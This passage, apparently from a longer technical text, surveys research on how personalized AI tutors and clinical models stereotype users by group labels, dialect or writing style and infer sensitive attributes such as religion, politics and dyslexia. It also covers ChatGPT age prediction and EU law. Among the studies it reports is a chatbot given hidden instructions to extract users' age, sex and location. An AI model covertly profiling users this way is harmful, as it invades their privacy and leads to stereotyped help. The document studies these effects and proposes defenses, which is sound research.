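The essays were identical, so any real grammar problem was equally visible under every label. When the prompt mentioned a learning disability, the words typical of that feedback rose from 3.3% to 6.6% of the total. The researchers had picked those words because they distinguished the feedback, which inflates the increase, but the comments clearly show that the content changed. One model's comment on an essay labeled as a Hispanic student's was that the student could mention "family responsibilities" as a reason not to do community service.

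A model trained to imitate hundreds of teachers responding to students with dyslexia might unlearn the stereotypes it picked up in pretraining, but one trained on only three would probably keep most of them. None of these studies compares a model before and after imitation training, so they don't show how many demonstrations it takes.

Group labels also affect judgments of ability. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models rated students in situations such as graduation planning. Of 756 combinations of group, situation and amount of information, 14.7% showed a significant bias. When the models had little other information about the student, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than an unlabeled student on a four-point scale, and affluent students 0.39 points higher. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025)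 describes a study in which ChatGPT gave the same piece of writing a lower score when the profile mentioned a low-income background or a weak school.

Models can also stereotype users based on how they write, even without an explicit identity label. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of identity in people's writing led models to apply different standards of care for the same symptoms and to recommend lower salaries to non-White job applicants.

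Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice, in the voice of someone under financial strain, and in a voice shaped by family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more errors with the second and third voices. In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most models diagnosed a different dementia, one known for hallucinations. Most were correct with the clinical version, which included "no hallucinations". The retellings also differed in length and added details, so the voice may not explain all of the extra errors.

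### Is medical advice unequal?

The evidence on medical advice is mixed. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations on urgency, tests and treatment differed by the patient's race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification.

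Young and Matthews found no such pattern for pain. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own, varying only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinicians' cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10. The six differences that were significant within a single configuration all favored Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the configuration, the same White man got a high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies.

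Earlier researchers found significant differences in GPT-2's and GPT-3's answers to the same cases, so models seem to have improved on this task. The result is less certain for opioid decisions than for pain ratings, and it covers only short, structured answers. Bias can remain in the wording and tone around a decision. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models gave career advice to every group, but hedged more or changed their tone for some groups.

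### When better tailoring brings more stereotyping

Much of this problem would disappear if a model could tailor its help on request and otherwise ignore a person's group. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models that understand speech can do this. In one set of tasks, the model was instructed to take account of the speaker, for example by choosing between a men's and a women's razor. In another, it was given a clip of someone speaking and chose how the text should continue, without being asked to consider the speaker. The options included one that fitted a stereotype about the speaker's age or sex and one that contradicted it.

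For sex, the models that tailored better when asked also tended to choose more stereotyped continuations when nobody had asked them to tailor. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. There were only eight models, so other differences between them could explain this.

A comparison within each model is more convincing. When the prompt stated the speaker's age or sex, requested tailoring generally improved, but stereotyped choices also rose, by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers, 9 for young ones, 5 for women and 3 for men. MOSS-Audio could identify elderly speakers from their voices 96% of the time, yet stating their age in the prompt still raised its rate of stereotyped choices for them from 60% to 79%.

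Written transcripts produced similar results, so most of the stereotyping probably came from the underlying language models. The voices were synthetic, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions or, for age, a choice between a childlike and an adult style. Still, adding a user profile carries a similar risk, because a field that a model needs for one task can influence its behavior in tasks where the field is irrelevant.

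### Should a helper use group differences at all?

Some people think that ignoring a relevant group difference harms the group. A helper without a profile still makes assumptions about the person, and these suit some people better than others. In the survey experiment, the seven models gave fairly similar answers when they knew nothing about the respondent, and profiles brought most of them closer to people's real views. Some medical advice depends on sex. Hoffman and colleagues, who documented false beliefs about race, also list some true statements, including that Black people are more likely than White people to have a stroke. A doctor who ignored that might check a Black patient's blood pressure too late.

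Others hold that people should be judged on evidence about them as individuals. Ambilduke and colleagues consider tailoring to age or sex appropriate only when the user asks for it, because guessing what someone wants from her age or sex can be stereotyping. They point out that other tests of speech models reward unrequested tailoring, such as imitating the speaker's accent. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, object to using race in particular. They argue that it is a poor guide to a patient's body because racial groups aren't genetically distinct and nobody can measure race reliably. Stroke rates can still differ between racial groups, but the difference may be due to how people live and what care they get, which a doctor could ask about directly.

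The second view has force even when the statistics are correct. Suppose 20% of students at one school and 60% at another are advanced, and that advanced students answer 90% of questions correctly while the others answer 40%. A tutor that uses Bayes' rule would estimate the chance that a student is advanced as follows:

| Correct answers in a row | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
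| 2 | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 87% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 99% |

This tutor responds to each student's answers, so it isn't stereotyping in the sense used here. But if it assigns advanced exercises once it is 95% sure, a student from the first school must answer six questions correctly and a student from the second only four. Without the school in their profiles, and with equal numbers from each, both would need five. Ignoring the school would therefore add only one question for students from the second school and remove one for students from the first.

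When evidence about a person arrives this quickly, a helper loses little by ignoring the person's group. The dispute is harder to settle when waiting for that evidence is dangerous, as with a stroke. A reasonable compromise is to let group features influence what the helper checks first, but not what it concludes. For example, an English tutor could give a Polish speaker an early exercise on "a" and "the" and drop the topic if she gets it right.

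### Swapping identities

The earlier test of changing one profile field can also reveal unjustified differences, if the developer changes only the person's identity. Young and Matthews compared how often this changed a model's answer with how often the answer changed when they ran the same prompt again. The difference is the excess:

$$\text{excess} = P(a \neq a' \mid \text{identity changed}) - P(a \neq a' \mid \text{identity unchanged})$$

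where $a$ and $a'$ are the answers from two separate runs. In their larger study, the median excess was only 0.005. A test without the second term would have mistaken the models' randomness for bias.

Using only one name to represent a group can also mislead. Google's gemma3 12B rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the results would have suggested a racial difference that was mostly due to his name.

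Conclusions about whether a model is biased can depend on how a user's identity is signaled. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared explicit labels, names, dialect and past conversations. Conclusions based on a single cue conflicted with the majority in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. For race, conclusions based on dialect conflicted most often, while those based on names rarely did. A tutor that passes a bias test with explicit labels may therefore fail when a student writes in dialect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that developers should compare a model's explanations as well as its answers, because it can reach the same answer while making assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine.

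For a clone, the developer should run the same swap on the experts and on the model before imitation training. If the experts' help changes and the original model's doesn't, the clone probably learned the difference from the demonstrations. If only the original model's help changes, pretraining is the likelier source. To test whether the clone replaces people with their group's average, which swapping identities won't reveal, the developer can keep the identity fixed and change the evidence about the person. For example, a student labeled "dyslexia" could write quickly and accurately. If the clone's help stays the same when experts would change theirs, the clone is relying on the label.

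These comparisons don't show whether a difference is justified. Someone has to decide whether it serves a need, and the experts may not be the right people to do that.

### Recording needs and correcting for identity

Recording needs instead of identities is the most obvious remedy, and it works best when the need comes from the patient. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied the number every time and the other two usually did, so race and sex could have almost no effect on the models' ratings. But if doctors undertreat women who report the same pain as men, a clone of those doctors can do so too. Needs may also be recorded unevenly. In the emergency data, nurses were 10% less likely to record women's pain scores than men's.

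Describing a need in broad terms can lead to stereotyping, just as naming an identity can. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the label "learning disability" led to simpler and less demanding feedback. A more specific description, such as "reads slowly and prefers to hear long explanations", would leave less room for assumptions, but nobody has tested whether it reduces stereotyping.

Singh and colleagues tested something similar in medicine. They had each model rewrite the patient's story as clinical facts, leaving out money worries, family and metaphor, and then answer from the rewritten version. This cut the accuracy gap between voices from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points and raised accuracy for the two disadvantaged voices by 3.9 points. The rewriting also added some invented details, so a person should check the facts. Putting the facts into a fixed form narrowed the gap about as much,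 but the answers were 7.1 points less accurate than those based on the rewritten version.

When the experts are biased, leaving identity out of the profile can shift the bias to related fields. Suppose doctors give pain relief to 67% of men and 60% of women in equal pain. Suppose also that half the patients are women, and that women make up 80% of patients who arrive with a child and 20% of the others. A clone trained without data on patients' sex will learn to give pain relief to 61.4% of patients with a child and 65.6% of those without.

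The earlier remedy for therapists' habits, averaging the clone's predictions, works here too, with identity $g$ in place of the therapist:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s, n) = \sum_g P(g)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s, n, g)$$

where $n$ is the person's recorded needs. The clone can then attribute the difference to sex instead of to the child, and it gives pain relief to 63.5% of both groups. This removes the difference without showing that 63.5% is right, and it would also remove differences that serve a real need. It works less well when the situation is free text, since the model may learn part of the bias from names or phrasing.

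### Letting individual evidence decide

More evidence about a person seems to reduce the influence of her profile, but it doesn't always override it. The bias against low-income students was strongest when the models knew little about them. But Tan and colleagues' models had a whole essay to read, and a one-sentence label still changed their feedback. Telling a model to disregard a cue has little effect. When Singh and colleagues instructed models to ignore how patients described their symptoms, the gap shrank by only 14%, mainly because the models became less accurate on descriptions in the clinical voice.

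A firmer method is to remove the label partway through the lesson. A clone trained with some profile fields blanked out can start with the student's recorded level and first language, then continue without them after a few messages. The developer can check this by swapping a field at different points in the lesson. The effect of swapping the level should shrink toward zero as the lesson goes on, but the effect of swapping a goal, such as the interview in June, should not. Even then, guidance should stay low for identity fields, because it exaggerates whatever the model has learned about a group.

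Asking the person is the most direct way to get individual evidence, but it matters what the helper asks. If a tutor asks a student whether she has a learning disability and stores the answer, it creates the same label that changed the feedback in Tan and colleagues' study. It could instead ask whether she would like comments on her grammar, her argument or both. A patient in severe pain can't answer many questions, so a helper also needs sensible defaults, but it can at least ask her to rate her pain and use that rating.

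## How sensitive attributes are inferred and exposed

A student who doesn't want an AI tutor to know about her dyslexia can leave that field of her profile blank. The developer can also delete the field for everyone. In both cases the tutor may still act on a guess. If $u$ stands for the possible values of the missing field, the ideal general policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,u)$$

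where $p(u \mid s)$ is the chance that a person in situation $s$ has profile $u$. The general policy therefore mixes the help that experts give to different kinds of people, in proportions that depend on what each person's words suggest about her.

Suppose 10% of students have dyslexia. Teachers know which ones, and offer to read texts aloud to 80% of them and to 10% of the others. A certain spelling pattern appears in the writing of 45% of students with dyslexia and 5% of the rest, so it is nine times likelier among students with dyslexia. The odds of dyslexia start at 1 to 9, and seeing the pattern makes them even. A clone without the dyslexia field would behave as follows:

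| What the clone has seen | Chance of dyslexia | Chance that it offers audio |
|---|---|---|
| No writing yet | 10% | 17% |
| Writing with the pattern | 50% | 45% |
| Writing without the pattern | 6% | 14% |

To do this, the clone only has to learn how often teachers offered audio after such spelling, and learning that lowers its loss. It doesn't need a concept of dyslexia. A student who kept quiet about her dyslexia might be glad of the offer. But a clone can pick up clues to religion or sexual orientation in the same way, and she may not want a tutor to respond to those.

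A developer can block the guess by averaging with $p(u)$ instead of $p(u \mid s)$, as in the earlier correction for therapists' habits. The clone would then offer audio 17% of the time, regardless of a student's spelling. This works only if the training data record who has dyslexia.

### Clues in ordinary writing

By 2023, language models could already infer a lot about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected public comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to guess attributes such as age, income and location. In an invented example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

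GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers couldn't ask the users, so they counted a guess as right if it matched their own reading of the comments. They included only attributes they were quite certain about, so the figure applies to people who had left enough clues for a human reader. The main change was that the model, by the researchers' estimate, did the work for a hundredth of the price of human readers and in far less time.

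Removing obvious clues from the text gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool deleted place names, dates, organizations and similar details, GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that human readers found easiest to identify, but by only 8 points for the hardest.

A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out clues. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out users' age, sex and where they lived. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users were told not to reveal these facts. A tutor constantly asks questions, so it would collect such clues even if nobody intended it to.

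### A picture of the user inside the model

A model's guess about a user can affect its replies without appearing in them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such guesses inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read an attribute from the numbers inside a model as it processes a conversation. On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the user's age group, gender, education and social class with 91% to 98% accuracy.

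The researchers then changed those internal numbers to see whether the model's replies would change. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. They tried 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings at least 93% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model forms something like $p(u \mid s)$ and uses it in its replies. They don't show how much such guesses affect an ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the user.

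The probes were less accurate with real people. Nineteen volunteers, mostly students and researchers, talked to the model about clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes correctly identified 78% of their ages, genders and education levels. Averaged over the whole conversation, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

### Months of conversation

A tutor or companion that someone uses for months has much more to go on. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. They first removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, then guessed each person's details from the remaining messages. The scores below combine how often its guesses were right with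 how many members of each group it found, and 1 is perfect:

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age band | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model guessed a user's gender or country correctly, it usually needed only the first 5% of the user's history. The country score may be inflated, because most Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese and the paper is inconsistent about whether place names were also removed.

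The errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It got the nationality wrong for about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often labeling them American or British, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group. People who fit the stereotypes therefore lose privacy, and the rest may get help meant for someone else.

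Zaman and Garimella also tested more sensitive attributes on 212 of the Indian users. The model scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. Religion was easier to infer from YouTube searches, with a score of 0.83, so conversations are not always the most revealing record of a person. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), though, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation.

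### From four opinions to a party

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT would infer users' politics and answer accordingly. The paper also summarizes earlier research in which models associated people's names with particular cultures. In the experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, that matched the views of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. They supplied the opinions through either custom instructions, which users write themselves, or ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from past conversations. They then asked eight questions in new chats.

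The answers about scientific developments were much the same for everyone. The news stories varied widely, even between two days when the opinions were the same, but the researchers found no link to politics. When they asked for three ways to improve America, the version with Republican opinions in its custom instructions recommended securing the border, and the Democratic version recommended clean energy. None of the four opinions concerned immigration or climate, so the model had apparently inferred a wider political outlook.

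The experiment was small, with only one answer to most questions in each condition. The researchers' numerical measure, word overlap, provides little support, because the two Republican versions (one using memory, the other custom instructions) shared no more of their vocabulary than Republican and Democratic versions did. The evidence is therefore mainly the researchers' reading of the answers.

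After eight messages about abortion, ChatGPT's memory also stored a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". The note could then influence later chats about other subjects.

### How help reveals the profile

Other people can infer a user's profile from the help she gets. Suppose 5% of the students in a class have dyslexia, and the tutor offers audio to 80% of them and 10% of the others. For a classmate who sees the offer on someone's screen, the chance that she has dyslexia rises from 5% to

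$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

If the classmate notices a second, independent sign with the same rates, such as unusually short texts, the chance is 77%.

Even perfectly tailored help reveals information about the user's profile. The mutual information $I(A;U \mid S)$, introduced earlier as the gain from knowing the profile, also measures how much the action reveals about the profile to someone who can see the situation. A perfect clone of the experts therefore reveals exactly as much per action as they did. But a software company can store every reply, whereas usually only a few people in the room see a teacher's help.

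Guidance makes the exposure worse because it exaggerates differences between groups. With $g = 3$, the tutor in this example would offer audio to almost every student with dyslexia and to 5% of the others, and the classmate's estimate would rise from 30% to 50%.

An offer made to everyone reveals nothing about the person who receives it. If the tutor put an audio button on every page, a student would reveal something only by pressing it. This works well for help that takes very few resources to provide, but a care home can't offer every resident an hour of a carer's time.

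### A robot that needs a password

Someone who can operate a personalized system can learn about its owner without seeing the owner use it. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* gives the example of a kitchen robot that has learned how its owner likes her burgers. Anyone else who runs the robot can learn her preferences by watching it cook, even if the training data are secure.

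Their method, PRoP, gives each user a secret key, such as a password. A small network converts the key into a list of numbers $\delta_i$, which rescale the signals $z_i$ passing through a layer of the robot's policy:

$$z_{i+1} = f\big(W_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta_i)\,z_i + b_i\big)$$

Here $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's ordinary weights, and $f$ is a fixed function. Without a key, every number in $\delta_i$ is 1 and the policy runs unchanged. In training, the policy learns to follow the owner's preferences with the right key, and to behave like the general policy with no key or a wrong one. Some of the wrong keys used in training differ from the right one by a single bit, so that an attacker can't get closer to the right key by trial and error.

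In simulations, PRoP personalized better and leaked less than two alternatives that also used keys. Twelve people then ordered sandwiches, which a robot arm assembled using the right key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. PRoP again did best on average, but not all of its advantages were statistically significant. It leaked significantly less than one of the alternatives.

A tutor could use such a key to keep a student's brother from finding out about her dyslexia if he borrowed her tablet. The key wouldn't help if he were sitting beside her, because he could see how the tutor tailored its help to her. The evidence is also purely experimental, and nobody has proved that a skilled attacker with a copy of the policy couldn't extract the preferences without the key.

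### Guessing users' ages

The best-known deployed example of profile inference is age prediction in ChatGPT, which began rolling out in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists clues the system uses, including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active and how long they have had the account. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026), the system applies safer settings when a user's age is uncertain.

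The consequences grew in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that anyone the system predicts to be under 18 gets this version automatically. It avoids romantic language and isn't supposed to call itself a friend. Parents can also set hours when it guides students through their work instead of giving them answers.

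ChatGPT's age-detection system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people, though OpenAI keeps adjusting the system and the rate may have changed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the teenage version and considered having to prove their age an invasion of privacy.

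A test by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, found that the system can be slow to react. Over a week, testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 messages on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after the testers had repeatedly written that they were 13. One reply referred to the user's age, so the chatbot had used that information even though the account was still classified as an adult's. Limiting what goes into a stored profile therefore doesn't necessarily limit what the model uses in conversation.

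To appeal a wrong age prediction, adults have to send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops predicting a user's age once it has been verified. In *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a fast way to verify their age like this. OpenAI now adds on its help page that the option isn't available on every account, though adults whom a new prediction has moved to the teenage version can use it at any time. Users can also object by email.

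### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. Organizations may process this data only with a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent.

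This protection extends to inferences. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required an authority to publish officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that Article 9 applied because a declaration could name the official's partner and so indirectly reveal his sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a tutor that stores "probably dyslexic" in a profile is very likely processing health data, even if the student never mentioned dyslexia.

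Zaman and Garimella, following the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR offers "virtually no protection" against inferred data. That claim is too strong after the 2022 ruling, but they have a point about enforcement, because a guess that exists only in the numbers inside a model never appears in a record the student could ask to see or correct.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a developer whose model learned to target vulnerable users can't use lack of intent as a defense. Because the harm must be significant, the ban would probably cover a chatbot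 that pushes people in debt to gamble but not a tutor that flatters anxious students.

Article 5 also bans most systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, and systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. These bans don't cover inference from typed text, so a school's AI tutor is allowed to infer anxiety from the words a student types, but not from her voice unless it does so for medical or safety reasons.

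The EU adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They add a ban concerning intimate imagery from 2 December, according to the law firm Legance (2026). More important for a cloned helper, they let developers process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. This permission covers high-risk systems and others, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. It may matter in practice because a developer who wants to average over dyslexia or ethnicity needs data on that attribute.

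Proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes an exception, with safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* object that companies would no longer need consent for most AI uses of personal data. They also expect many pseudonymous identifiers to fall outside the GDPR, although the governments' text keeps the current definition of personal data.

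### What each defense costs

**Collecting fewer fields** reduces what a company can leak or misuse, but people who need unusual help may stop getting it. In the example at the start of this section, these are the rates at which the tutor would offer audio:

| What the tutor uses | Students with dyslexia | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded diagnosis | 80% | 10% |
| A guess from spelling | 28% | 16% |
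| Neither | 17% | 17% |

Deleting the diagnosis field from the profile removes most of the extra help that students with dyslexia get, and also blocking the system from guessing the diagnosis removes the rest. Recording the need ("prefers audio") instead of the diagnosis would preserve the help, but someone who reads the field can still infer that the student has dyslexia, as can a classmate who sees the help being offered.

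**Letting users see and edit the profile** allows them to correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed volunteers the model's guesses about them and let them change those guesses. The volunteers rated their desire to see the guesses 6.1 out of 7 on average, and they used the controls to discover biases. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. But five volunteers were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, and one pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark herself as poor.

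The research tool from Balepur and colleagues takes a simpler approach, listing its inferences about a scientist with the passages that support them and letting her edit or switch off each one. This works well for a written profile, but a student who deletes "dyslexia" from an ordinary profile page changes only the record, and the model can make the same guess again from her next message. Chen and colleagues' controls instead changed the numbers inside the model, which a developer can do only with access to those numbers.

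**Storing the profile on the user's device** protects it from a breach of the company's database. But if the model runs on a server, the device still has to send the profile with each request. Running everything locally avoids this but usually means using a smaller model. Running locally also makes it harder for the developer to check whether the tutor is failing some group of students, because the check requires data about who the students are.

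**Limiting inference** is the most direct defense and the hardest to verify. *Tailored to you* (2026) instructed a model to use the facts that participants had provided but not to speculate about other attributes. Such an instruction is easy to add, but telling models to ignore how patients expressed themselves did little in the medical experiment described earlier. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that leakage can accumulate over repeated use. Deleting old conversations helps by giving a model less to infer from, but the tutor then forgets what it has learned about the student's English.

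When most people disclose a fact, those who stay silent can get worse help. Suppose 10 of every 100 students have dyslexia, and eight of those 10 record it in their profiles. The other 92 students leave the field blank, and only two of them have dyslexia. If the clone trains on these real blanks, it learns to treat a blank field as evidence against dyslexia. After seeing the spelling pattern, it estimates a 17% chance of dyslexia instead of 50%, and offers audio 22% of the time instead of 45%.

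The developer can avoid this by training on profiles blanked at random, as described earlier, so that a blank field carries no information. The tutor would then offer audio 45% of the time to any student who leaves the field blank and whose spelling shows the pattern, although five in six of these students don't have dyslexia. An unnecessary offer of audio does little harm, but giving a student easier texts because of a wrong guess could hold her back.
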